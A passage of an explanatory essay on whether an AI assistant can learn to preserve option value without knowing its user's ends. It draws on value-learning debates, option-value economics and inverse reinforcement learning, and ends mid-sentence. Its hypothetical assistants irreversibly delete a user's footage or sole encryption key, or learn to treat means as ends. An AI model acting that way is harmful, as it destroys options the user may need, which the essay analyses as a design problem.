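# Can an AI system learn to preserve option value without knowing the ends it serves?

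## The question and the terms it uses

Option value is the advantage of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, over committing now. It matters for AI because a system acting on a person's behalf rarely knows everything the person wants, and an irreversible action based on a wrong guess can't be corrected. People protect their options all the time, mostly without thinking about it. It is less clear whether an AI system can learn this habit by watching them and apply it in situations it hasn't been shown. The system may need some understanding of the ends that make the options worth keeping.

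Suppose an AI assistant is tidying a user's laptop overnight. The disk is nearly full, and one folder holds 200 gigabytes of raw video from a short film the user finished two years ago. The assistant can delete the footage, which frees the disk in seconds, or compress it and move it to an archive, which takes most of the night and leaves the rest of the tidying undone. The user is asleep and cannot answer a question. Archiving wastes the night if the user never opens the folder again, but deletion is a serious mistake if a festival asks for a longer cut in the spring. Most people would archive the footage. It is harder to say what an assistant would need to have learned to do the same.

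### Rewards, values and demonstrations

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), separates an agent, which chooses, from an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In the tidying case, the state includes the contents of the disk, the time and the fact that the user is asleep, and the actions are to delete the folder, archive it or leave it alone.

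A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. It can be a simple lookup table or a long search through possible futures. *Introduction*, the book's opening chapter, notes that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. So two assistants with the same policy would treat any given folder the same way, even if one represented the user's ends and the other did not. But two assistants that agree only on the folders in their training data can treat a new folder differently.

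A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. A value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) assigns a reward of 1 to a won chess position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. Under this reward function a queen is worth nothing in itself, but a player who keeps the queen is usually in a state of higher value, because the queen helps to win. Winning is an end (or "terminal goal"), something the player wants for its own sake, and keeping the queen is a means (or "instrumental goal").

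*Introduction* calls rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and could not exist without it. Agents nevertheless choose actions by value, which is much harder to estimate than reward. The chapter also describes a man making breakfast. He walks to the cupboard to get cereal, gets the cereal to fill his bowl, and fetches a spoon to eat with, all for nourishment. An observer would see many of these intermediate steps and at most one final goal.

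The old footage is like the queen in that nobody wants 200 gigabytes of unused video for its own sake. Its value depends on what the user may later want to do. Option value is therefore the value of a means, which comes from the end it serves. The difficulty is that the assistant may not know that end.

Time enters through discounting, which the textbook sets out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent maximizes the expected value of the return

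Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R stands for the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a given policy is then v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ⁻¹ of what it would count for at the next step. If a step is one day, a reward thirty days off keeps about 75 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 5 per cent at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". A myopic assistant has no reason to archive anything.

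So far the designer has supplied the reward function. Often nobody can write one down, so the designer uses demonstrations, which are recorded examples of behaviour. Learning a policy from demonstrations is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example. In the procedure that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, the designer chooses a measure of how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and training adjusts the policy until the average difference across the recordings is small. The method assumes that the expert acted optimally and that the state contains enough information to infer the right action. An assistant trained this way on recordings of many people dealing with folders would treat the film footage as those people treated similar folders.

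Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain them, and a planner can then maximize that function in situations the recordings don't cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual approach, which gives the reward function adjustable parameters and searches for the values that best explain the expert's trajectories. The textbook calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a person may archive old footage because they love the film or because their employer requires it.

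In practice the two methods differ less than their descriptions suggest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) that most work on inverse reinforcement learning still aims at imitation, in the hope of needing fewer examples and generalizing a little further. A comment on the post describes a case where systems trained by the two methods would behave differently. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system can predict the details of X but not of Y. A system trained by cloning does X half the time and botches Y the other half, while one trained by inverse reinforcement learning can conclude that X earns an acceptable reward and do only X.

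### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* (2015), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described two extremes in how much of a person's ends an AI might try to learn. At the ambitious end, the AI learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing those goals after the person's death, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue subgoals radically unlike the person's own, on the grounds that they serve what the person really wants. At the narrow end, the AI learns the person's immediate goals, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognize as errors, but it leaves the larger plan alone.

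Christiano thought the ambitious project was very hard, and unclear even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and a full account of their preferences would also have to cover population ethics and technologies that do not exist yet. Shah defines the project more precisely in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximizing it. This is attractive because such a system could serve people's interests better than they do themselves, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them.

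Christiano himself raises an objection to the narrow approach. A clever enough machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, but a system that learns only nearby goals seems unable to use those plans. His main reply is that some means serve many different ends. People want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand better what they want. A system could learn these goals robustly and pursue them with its full ingenuity. It would need a sound concept of "meaningful control", but it would not have to settle the cases where human intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed.

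Those general means are very close to option value. Control and resources are worth having largely because people have not settled, or do not yet know, what they will want to do with them. Christiano's defence therefore depends on a narrow learner being able to acquire such abstract, open-ended means, and he does not explain in the essay how it would.

Christiano and Shah define narrow value learning differently, and the difference matters later. Christiano defines it as learning someone's instrumental goals, while Shah includes anything that produces the wanted behaviour in some limited domain, even pure imitation. When a reader pointed out the mismatch, Shah answered that the two definitions aim at the same thing, because an imitator would have to learn the instrumental goals to work well in a domain.

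### The exchange between Wei Dai and Rohin Shah

In 2019 Christiano's essay reappeared in Shah's series of posts on value learning. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, asked Shah what happens when a system has learned to value a means to an end and the world then changes. Dai said he would stop valuing US dollars if they no longer bought anything, and asked how a system that had learned to value dollars would find out. Shah replied that by default it would not, that someone would have to actively keep it working as intended, and that he knew of no literature on the problem.

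Dai then asked whether the user would have to foresee a devaluation and supply new training data before the AI sold everything else for dollars, or whether the AI would recognize when to ask. If it did, what should it do in the meantime if the user was asleep? Shah expected priorities to drift slowly, so a system could continue as before for a while. When unsure, it would preserve option value, and he hoped this behavior would arise from "try to help the human" without anyone having to code it in.

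Dai took this to mean that option value is one more instrumental value for the system to learn, and doubted that the system would learn it well. Dai thought it might be an especially complex instrumental value, hard to learn and harder to generalize. It looks simple to people because it is simple once the terminal goals are given, but a narrow value learner does not have those goals. Dai compared it to a big multiplication table, which is simple and easy to extend for someone who knows that multiplication connects the entries, but complex for someone who memorizes them as unrelated facts and so can't use them to work out the next one.

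For the tidying assistant, the entries would be things like keeping the raw footage, keeping the tax receipts, throwing out the installer files and not cancelling the old phone number. A person immediately sees what these have in common, because a person can imagine why somebody might later want the phone number. Without that ability, the list looks arbitrary. The receipts are small and the footage is huge, yet both are kept, while the installer files are thrown out even though they are newer than either. The analogy assumes that the learner works only with brute facts, and it would take experiments to find out whether neural networks do. Dai worried that the learning would be difficult but did not claim it was impossible.

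Shah answered that when an agent is trying to help a person but is unsure what the person wants, keeping options open is robustly good. On this account, the behaviour follows from the aim to help and uncertainty about the goal. He was not proposing that a system learn option value from examples.

He then conceded that the argument might fail for instrumental goals, because a system that looks only a little way ahead may expect to do better by picking the most likely goal and acting on it. Suppose, for illustration, that deleting the footage brings one more unit of reward by morning than archiving it. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the user cares about recutting the film, in which case deleting the footage will lose 20 units thirty days from now. The expected loss is 2 units before discounting. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, it counts for about 1.5, so the assistant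 archives the footage. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.1, so an assistant that is equally unsure about the user and also trying to help deletes the footage.

Dai objected that a narrow value learner has only an algorithm that infers nearby goals, with no intuitive notion of helping someone to fall back on. Dai found it hard to see how a system that doesn't try to learn terminal goals could be uncertain about them in a useful way. Uncertainty about long-term instrumental goals might be enough, but Dai asked why the system shouldn't then learn the terminal ones. Shah replied that he had used "help" to mean optimizing the goals that narrow value learning infers. He added that some instrumental goals are long-term, such as gaining resources to influence the far future, and that people can often name these while remaining unsure of their terminal goals. He asked Dai to treat most of this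 as speculation that would depend on the details of the learning method.

The last round, about resources, seems to me the most important. A system could memorize how much a gram of each resource was worth under the conditions it had seen, or it could learn "resource" as a general concept and work out what counts as one somewhere new. Shah meant the general concept, learned to roughly a human level of skill. Dai replied that humans manage this because they already have a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values, and asked how anybody could rank resources in a novel situation without at least a rough idea of their final use. Shah largely agreed. He expected the AI to have picked up some idea of terminal values, for instance that people do not want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering, without being able to turn that idea into a function to maximize. So by the end neither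 of them was defending a learner with no knowledge of ends.

### Three meanings of "without knowing the ends"

Part of the trouble in that exchange is that the phrase covers three different conditions, and Dai's objection bears on them very unequally.

A system may have no representation of ends. The clearest case is a cloned policy, which maps states to actions and has no part designed to represent what the user wants. Shah allows that such methods can produce wanted behaviour without explicitly representing preferences, but he expects that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer them, perhaps implicitly. The boundary between systems that represent ends and those that don't is blurry, because a large network may come to encode ends that no designer put there. If a system encodes none, the multiplication-table worry applies in full.

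A system may instead represent its possible ends as a set of candidate reward functions, with a probability for each, but not know which one is right. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was uncertain about the king's reward function could have asked, before doing much damage, whether he meant even food. Maximizing expected reward can lead such a system to keep options open, and how often it does depends on the discount rate. Dai's worry applies much less here, because the system has the rule that generates the table. The hard part is then the list of candidates, which somebody has to supply or the system has to learn, and which may leave out what the user wants.

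Or a system may have a rough idea of the ends but never try to maximize them. Shah settled on this view, and Dai offered a human assistant as the model. A good assistant knows enough about the employer's deepest goals to see that a passport matters more than a parking receipt, but does not set out to maximize those goals. The rough idea helps the system interpret the nearer goals. Shah accepted, with some unease, that much of his hope amounted to using narrow value learning to build corrigibility, the disposition of a system to accept correction and remain under human control. Neither of them said how rough the idea can be before it stops helping.

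All three kinds of assistant might archive the film, so the user couldn't tell from that which one was running. A more unusual file would distinguish them better. Suppose the disk also holds a two-kilobyte file, untouched for years, that contains the only key to an encrypted backup. If the people in the recordings kept their large media files and deleted small, old ones, a cloned policy may well delete the key. An assistant with a distribution over ends and a model of what the key opens can work out that nearly every candidate end involving the backup depends on that file. An assistant with only a rough idea of the ends might keep it too, provided that idea includes people wanting to get back into things they have locked.

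## Whether option value can be defined without ends

Suppose a person will get either x or y and has one of two possible ends. Under end A, x is worth 10 and y is worth nothing. Under end B, the values are reversed. An assistant can discard one of the two options now, or keep both until the person finds out which end they have.

If the two ends are equally likely, committing to either x or y brings 10 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 5. If the assistant keeps both options available, the person takes x under A and y under B and gets 10 either way. The option value of keeping both is the difference, 5.

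In general, let M be the option set and let u stand for a possible end, written as a function that gives each item m in M a number. E stands for the average over the possible ends, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who will learn u before choosing can take the best item under each end, so M is worth E[max u(m)] to them. Someone who has to commit now can do no better than the item with the best average, which brings max E[u(m)]. So

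option value of M = E[max u(m)] − max E[u(m)]

where both maxima run over the items in M. The result is never negative, because the item with the best average is still there after the wait. It is zero when one item is best under every end that has any chance of being the right one. In the example it comes to 10 times the probability of the less likely end. If A has probability 0.9, committing to x brings 9 and keeping both still brings 10, so the option value falls to 1.

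The formula applies to a person who learns everything before choosing. Suppose they only get a hint about their end that is right 80 per cent of the time. With equally likely ends, following the hint brings 8 on average, so keeping both options is worth 3 more than committing. When A has probability 0.9, the same hint is worth nothing, and so is keeping y. Even after a hint that points to B, A is more than twice as likely (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so the person would take x regardless.

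This definition uses ends twice, in the list of candidates u and in the probabilities used to compute E. An assistant with no idea of the user's ends has neither, and the question is whether anything else could replace them.

### The forest and the farm

Economists came to the idea by studying whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible development. They found that leaving the land alone has extra value if the decision-maker expects to learn more about what the land is worth. Environmental economists call this quasi-option value.

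*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farmland now, clear later or leave standing. The farm income is certain, but the forest's value is not, because nobody knows yet whether its plants contain valuable genetic information. Leaving the forest standing for good brings 320 if they do and 60 if they don't, while clearing it later brings 140. To complete the example, suppose that the odds are even and that clearing now brings 200. Leaving the forest for good is then worth 190 on average, so an owner who had to commit today would do better to clear it. But an owner who waits to find out can keep the forest if the plants prove valuable and clear it if they don't, which is worth 230 on average. The quasi-option value is 230 minus the 200 from the better commitment, or 30. This is already net of the cost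 of waiting, since clearing later brings 60 less than clearing now.

The "quasi" is there because environmental economists had already used "option value" for the gap between what a person would pay now for uncertain future access to a thing and the benefit they expect from it. That gap comes from risk aversion and can be negative, whereas the forest owner above gains by waiting without being averse to risk. Investment theorists developed a concept similar to quasi-option value, called real options, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related. Both require an irreversible step, an uncertain payoff and a prospect of learning by waiting.

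The calculation is the same whether the uncertainty is about a fact, as it is for the owner, or about what a person wants, as it is for the tidying assistant. Its result is only as good as the values put into it. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the value of the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

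### From a taste for larger sets to a list of ends

The forest owner starts with a list of possible values and works out which options to keep. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps instead started with only a person's ranking of option sets, from which the person will later choose one item, and showed when a list of possible ends could explain that ranking. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain the idea with a diner who must choose today the menu for a dinner several months away. A diner who already knows what they will want gains nothing from having a choice of dishes. If they prefer a menu with fish and steak to one with only steak, they like a menu with only fish just as much as the one with both. If they strictly prefer the pair to either dish alone, they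 must be unsure which they will want.

The theorem needs three conditions. The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are consistent, so that a menu better than a second one is also better than anything worse than the second. A menu is always at least as good as any part of it. And if adding certain dishes to a menu brings nothing, adding them still brings nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that whenever a ranking of menus from a finite stock of dishes meets these conditions, there is a list of possible future tastes s, each with its own utilities U(m, s), such that the person ranks menus by

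V(M) = Σₛ max U(m, s)

with the maximum over the dishes in M. This is the worth of an option set from the start of the section, with equally likely ends.

The condition about adding dishes rules out items that are useful only in combination, such as the encrypted backup and the small file with its key. Adding the key to a set without the backup adds no value, but adding it to a set that contains the backup adds a lot, which the condition forbids. Kreps's person ends up with a single item, so the items have to be whole outcomes or courses of action, such as "gets the old files back", rather than the files that make them possible. To turn the files in a folder into an option set, an assistant has to know what each file could help someone do, which is already partway to knowing about ends.

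The list of tastes is also not unique. In an example that follows Dekel and colleagues, a diner prefers longer menus, whatever dishes they contain, and the only dishes are fish, steak and curry. One list that fits has three tastes, each of which gives 1 to its favourite dish and 0 to the other two, so V is the number of dishes on the menu. Another list has three tastes that give 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. The first taste ranks fish, then steak, then curry; the second ranks steak, then curry, then fish; and the third ranks curry, then fish, then steak. With this list, V is 3 for every one-dish menu, 5 for every pair and 6 for the full menu. The two lists have no taste in common, yet they rank all the menus in the same way.

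Dekel and colleagues get around this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and curry, and the restaurant adds a toss between fish and curry. With the tastes that care only about a favourite, V stays at 2, because none of them values the new toss above the best item already on the menu. With the rotating tastes, V rises from 4.5 to 5, because a diner who ranks curry first, fish second and steak last values the new toss at 1.5 and the other items at only 1. A diner's reaction to the extra toss therefore shows which list is right. The three economists prove that if every possible taste values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, the ranking of menus determines the set of tastes. The main condition, a mild one, is that the person doesn't care whether the menu also offers coin tosses among the items already on it. In a corrigendum, Dekel,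 Lipman and colleagues (2007) had to strengthen two other conditions, which belong to more specialized versions of the result.

Even with lotteries, a person's ranking of option sets doesn't determine the probabilities they give to the ends. Someone who gives end A a probability of 0.9 and end B 0.1, with 10 at stake under A and 90 under B, ranks option sets exactly as someone does who finds the ends equally likely and has 18 at stake in each. Only the product of probability and stake affects the ranking. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski 2009) tries to separate beliefs from tastes by letting the choice of menu depend on information that the person receives. Ahn and Sarver (2013) add the choices that the person later makes from the menu. Their method recovers the probabilities, and it can also show that the person completely overlooked a taste they turned out to have. In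 the tidying case, their method would require a record of what people later opened as well as what they kept.

Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that more options are never worse. People sometimes want fewer options because they expect temptation, gain an advantage over someone else by committing, or find a long menu tiresome to think through. A user who asks the assistant to take a game off the work laptop wants a smaller option set. So whether even this modest assumption holds depends on what the person wants.

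### "Can be described as" is not "represents"

Kreps's theorem doesn't resolve Wei Dai's worry. It implies that an assistant that has learned a consistent preference for larger option sets can be described as uncertain about the user's ends, but not that the assistant has any idea of ends. The theorem is about the ranking of option sets, and very different mechanisms can produce the same ranking.

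For a finite stock of items, anyone can build suitable tastes mechanically. Each menu gets a taste that assigns 0 to every item that would add nothing to that menu and 1 to every other item. If the ranking meets Kreps's conditions, these tastes reproduce it when combined by a suitable increasing rule, which need not be a sum. The tastes are derived from the ranking, and whoever made the ranking may never have thought about them. A program that prefers the longer of two lists also meets the conditions, though nobody would attribute ends to it.

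Dekel and colleagues compare their result to Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which gives conditions on a person's choices under which the person acts as if they had probabilities in mind. Economists normally don't ask whether the person really does. Dekel and colleagues find that question harder for their own result, because they set out to model someone who cannot list everything that might happen, and ended up with someone who behaves as if they could list every way that what happens might matter to them. They decline to say whether their agent really foresees those possibilities.

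That reticence matters little for a theory of choice over a fixed stock of items, but it matters a great deal for a system that has to deal with new ones. Three items make seven possible menus, and a stored table that ranks the menus sensibly meets Kreps's conditions as well as any thinker does. With twenty items the table has 1,048,575 rows, but the same holds in principle. If a twenty-first item then appears, it has no value under the tastes that a theorist infers from the table, because the table didn't include it. A system that represents candidate ends can estimate what the item would be worth under each of them. Dai's multiplication table illustrates the same difference.

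If an assistant's choices break the theorem's conditions, no list of ends of the kind Kreps describes can explain them. An assistant would break the conditions, for example, by keeping the receipts when the phone number is also at risk and discarding them when it isn't. Meeting the conditions shows only that its choices are consistent over the items tried.

### Counting options

The most direct way to define option value without ends is to look only at the options themselves. Welfare economists have written about this because some of them hold that freedom of choice has value apart from what people do with it. In Foster (2010), *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a graduate named Jill chooses civil engineering from a wide range of careers. A second Jill enters the same career because it was the only one open to her. An evaluation based only on outcomes treats the two lives as equal, and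 many people feel that this misses something.

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they compare.

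Together these conditions allow only one ranking, by number of options, though each sounds harmless alone. Suppose someone can get to work by train, car or bus. The train alone offers as much freedom as the car alone. Adding the bus to both preserves the tie, so train and bus together offer as much as car and bus. The same step with other options makes all pairs equal, then all triples, and so on. Train and car together offer more than the train alone, so after adding the bus to both, all three offer more than train and bus. Sets of the same size therefore rank equally, and larger sets always rank higher.

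Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find out which one is responsible. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always raising it, the only alternative to counting is a ranking that treats all sets as equal. If one also drops the part about removing options, a few more rankings become possible, which count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. The axiom that makes all single options equal rules that out, and it is very hard to accept for an assistant. If the disk has room for only one folder, the axiom makes the footage and the installer files equally good to keep.

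Counting options gives poor results when some are near-duplicates. If the user once exported the finished film forty times at slightly different sizes, counting favours keeping the forty exports over keeping the footage, the tax receipts and the phone number. Counting also fails when some options are worthless. Foster borrows an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in which one set has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option and another has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. The two sets tie by count, and adding a dreadful option to the bad set puts it ahead. Sen holds that freedom concerns what people value and have reason to value, so measuring how much freedom a set offers requires asking what people think of its options.

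A defender of counting can answer that this uses information which, by assumption, nobody has. Foster grants that if options can't be told apart by quality, little besides counting is available. Pattanaik and Xu were also concerned with the intrinsic value of freedom, and an objection about its usefulness doesn't apply to that. But an assistant usually preserves options because someone may want to use them, so it matters what assumption about the user would justify counting.

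Foster's paper contains an answer based on a measure that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995. Arrow scored an option set by the expected utility of its best item, averaged over the preferences the person might turn out to have, which is E[max u(m)] again. If every logically possible ranking of the options is equally likely, and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself, then this measure ranks sets by how many options they contain. With three options and no ties, for example, the best option scores 3, the middle one 2 and the worst 1, so a single option is worth 2 on average, a pair 2.67 and all three together 3.

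An assistant that measures option value by counting options behaves as if the user were equally likely to have any possible preferences. It treats the user as no more likely to want an intact copy of a tax receipt than a corrupted one. The assistant is therefore still relying on ends, in effect a very odd list of them, all weighted equally. Methods that give every future state the same weight involve a similar implicit choice.

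Foster describes a way to rank sets of options without assigning weights. It puts one set above another only if its best item is at least as good as the other's best item under every preference the person might have. This requires a list of possible preferences but no probabilities, and a short list can settle many comparisons. In Sen's example, where everyone prefers the three good options to the three bad ones, any set with a good option beats any set without one. But if the list contains every logically possible preference, the ranking shows only that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. It then favours keeping everything, which doesn't help an assistant decide what to delete from a full disk.

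### Whether diversity can repair the count

The forty exports suggest that we should instead measure how different the options are and give little credit for near-duplicates. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares counting options with ranking sets by their range. If we describe each way of getting to work by its price and duration, the options become points on a chart, and a set scores well when its points spread over a wide region. A second car at about the same price and speed adds almost nothing, while a slow, cheap bus adds a lot.

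Nobody has mentioned what the traveller wants here, but somebody chose price and duration as the axes. If colour were a third axis, a red car and a blue one would be far apart. They seem alike because few travellers choose a car for commuting by its colour, but they may not be alike at all for a photographer who needs one in a picture. Someone also has to set the scales by deciding how many minutes count for as much as a pound.

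The difficulty is easier to see with files. Compared byte by byte, a video and a recompressed copy of it have almost nothing in common, though they are interchangeable for nearly every purpose. Two encryption keys that differ in one character are almost identical by the same measure, but only one of them opens the backup. To get both cases right, a measure has to compare what people can do with the files, and the possible uses are unlimited until someone specifies which ones count.

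Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) avoid choosing axes by looking at what people pick. In their simplest measure, a person's choice is more dissimilar when fewer other people make the same one. This makes diversity observable, but the measure is derived from people's preferences, so it cannot replace knowledge of those preferences.

The formula with ends needs no separate measure of similarity. Suppose x has a duplicate that is also worth 10 under A and nothing under B. If A and B are equally likely, x and its duplicate together are worth 5, the same as x alone, whereas x and y together are worth 10. For this purpose, two options are duplicates when their values rise and fall together across the possible ends.

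I think similarity measures can still be useful to a system that doesn't know its user's ends. A measure that treats recompressed videos as alike and different keys as different will serve many users, most of whom its designer has never met. It works because people's ends have a lot in common, and the measure reflects some of what they share, through either its designer's choices or the data a network learned it from. It therefore contains rough information about ends in general, though none about this user's in particular. Shah and Dai reached a similar conclusion. The diversity literature doesn't supply a measure that works without that general information.

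### Reversibility and caution

"Keep your options open", "don't do anything irreversible" and "be careful" are different pieces of advice, though people often treat them as one. In many cases they lead to the same action. Archiving the footage, for example, follows all three. But a system that has learned one in place of another will go wrong when they call for different actions.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes an action as reversible to the extent that its effects would fade by themselves or someone could deliberately undo them. Clearing a primary forest is irreversible, but a secondary forest may grow there later and may look much the same. Judging how reversible an action is requires knowing what would count as restoring the old state, and for most purposes that depends on which features of that state people cared about.

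An action can be irreversible without removing any option worth having. If the assistant overwrites a log of where the mouse pointer was last March, the log can't be recovered, but hardly any end would give someone a reason to want it back. Conversely, a reversible action can remove a valuable option. Suppose the assistant moves the footage to a remote store from which a restore takes two weeks. The move can be undone, but if the festival's deadline is Friday, the longer cut is no longer possible. Doing nothing can have the same effect. An assistant that leaves a renewal notice unanswered changes no files, but the user may lose the web address they have had for ten years. The same forum post warns that delay can mean missing an opportunity, and that waiting is better than acting now only if one expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial.

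Caution means avoiding bad outcomes, and one can often do that by giving up a choice. Suppose the user owns a small stake in a private company that doesn't let former shareholders back in, and a buyer offers a fixed sum for the stake. Selling is cautious, because the user can no longer lose the money if the company fails. It also closes an option for good, since the user can't share in the company's growth. The cash opens other options, such as paying off a loan, so whether the user ends up with more option value depends on what they might want the money for. An AI system following a rule to avoid risk would recommend the sale without considering any of this.

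Foster, drawing on Sen, gives an example in which option value and caution favour different items. Kamala likes films with dancing on some nights and films with fights on others. The numbers are how much she would enjoy each of three films in each mood.

| Film | Dancing mood | Fighting mood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −3 | 3 | −3 |

If Kamala will know her mood before she picks, having both w and z gives her 5 on a dancing night and 3 on a fighting night. If the moods are equally likely, the pair is worth 4 on average, while each film on its own averages 0, so the option value is 4. Adding y doesn't increase it, because she would never choose y. But if she has to book before she knows her mood, and wants above all to avoid a miserable evening, she should book y. A friend who can keep only two of the three films for her should therefore drop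 y if she will be there to choose, but keep it if the friend will have to choose for her.

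## What demonstrations reveal about means and ends

Kamala's friend can decide which films to keep because the friend knows about her two moods. An assistant that learns from demonstrations has only recordings of people keeping some things and discarding others, and has to work out what the things they kept were for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

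### One record, many ends

In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any recorded behavior, because it makes every action optimal. For a person who always takes a best action, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the rewards that fit as the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires the chosen action to be at least as good as some alternative, and a large region of possible rewards usually satisfies them all.

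Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a more exact result for a person whose choices are partly random. This person usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often when more is at stake. A number λ sets how random the choices are. Suppose an observer knows λ, the discount rate γ, the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the exact probability π(a|s) with which the person takes each action. The observer can then pick any value function v at all, and exactly one reward function f will go with it:

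f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A person with this reward would behave exactly as observed, and each state would be worth exactly what v assigns to it.

More recordings can't help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy. With ten states and three actions, a reward function consists of thirty numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so even a perfectly known policy supplies only twenty independent numbers. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state, and they correspond to the ten values in v.

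To see what this means for option value, suppose that a person archives old footage nine times in ten and otherwise deletes it, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Odds of nine to one imply that archiving is better for this person by log 9, or about 2.2, once everything has been taken into account. Part of the 2.2 may be immediate reward, and part may be the discounted value of having the archive later. The observed behaviour fits any division between the two, including these:

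| Why the person archives | Extra value of having the archive | Extra immediate reward for archiving |
|---|---|---|
| They like archiving | 0 | 2.2 |
| They may need the footage | 2.4 | 0 |
| They may need the footage, and hate archiving | 4.9 | −2.2 |

An observer watching these three people at their laptops could not tell them apart. The person in the first row values archiving purely as an end, and the person in the second values it purely as a means. For the person in the third, the archive is worth twice as much as it is for the second, but the work of making it offsets half of that benefit.

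An algorithm has to return some answer, and it may favour one row for reasons unrelated to the person. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume the demonstrator is myopic. Such a method attributes the whole choice to immediate reward, so it would pick the first row and conclude that people archive old footage because they like archiving.

### What imitation keeps and what it lacks

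Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward function. All three rows produce the same behaviour, so a system that copies that behaviour in familiar states doesn't need to know which row is right. It can also learn precautions that nobody explained. If the people in the recordings always duplicated their tax folder before renaming anything in it, the cloned policy will too, even if the designer never knew that a fault had once lost somebody's receipts.

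When conditions stay the same, learning a reward may bring no advantage. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine compared their reward-learning method with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. On a standard test with a simulated four-legged "ant", the expert scored 1,538, GAIL 1,359 and the reward learner 1,239.

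However, the copied policy reproduces the expert's actions without learning their purpose, so it has no basis for adapting them when conditions change. Fu and colleagues also trained both methods on an ant that ran normally, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The policy copied with GAIL failed to move forward. An ant trained afresh on a learned reward turned to face the right way and crawled with its hind legs. The expert had never demonstrated crawling, but it served the same end as running. This ant scored 130, compared with −59 for the copied policy and 316 for an ant trained on the true reward.

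The same could happen with the tax folder. Suppose the user moves the records to an online account, where renaming a file is harmless but one button closes the account and erases everything. A person who used to duplicate the folder for fear of losing it would download the records before clicking that button, but a cloned policy that links duplicating only to renaming would not. A large network may learn something broader, but the training examples don't require it to.

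### When a means becomes an end

A system that does learn a reward function can make a different mistake, which is to reward the means. Marklund and colleagues define this precisely. Let r be the person's true reward, which expresses only ends, and let V be the value function under the best policy. They judge policies by average reward per step, so V measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a given starting state than the long-run average would bring. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

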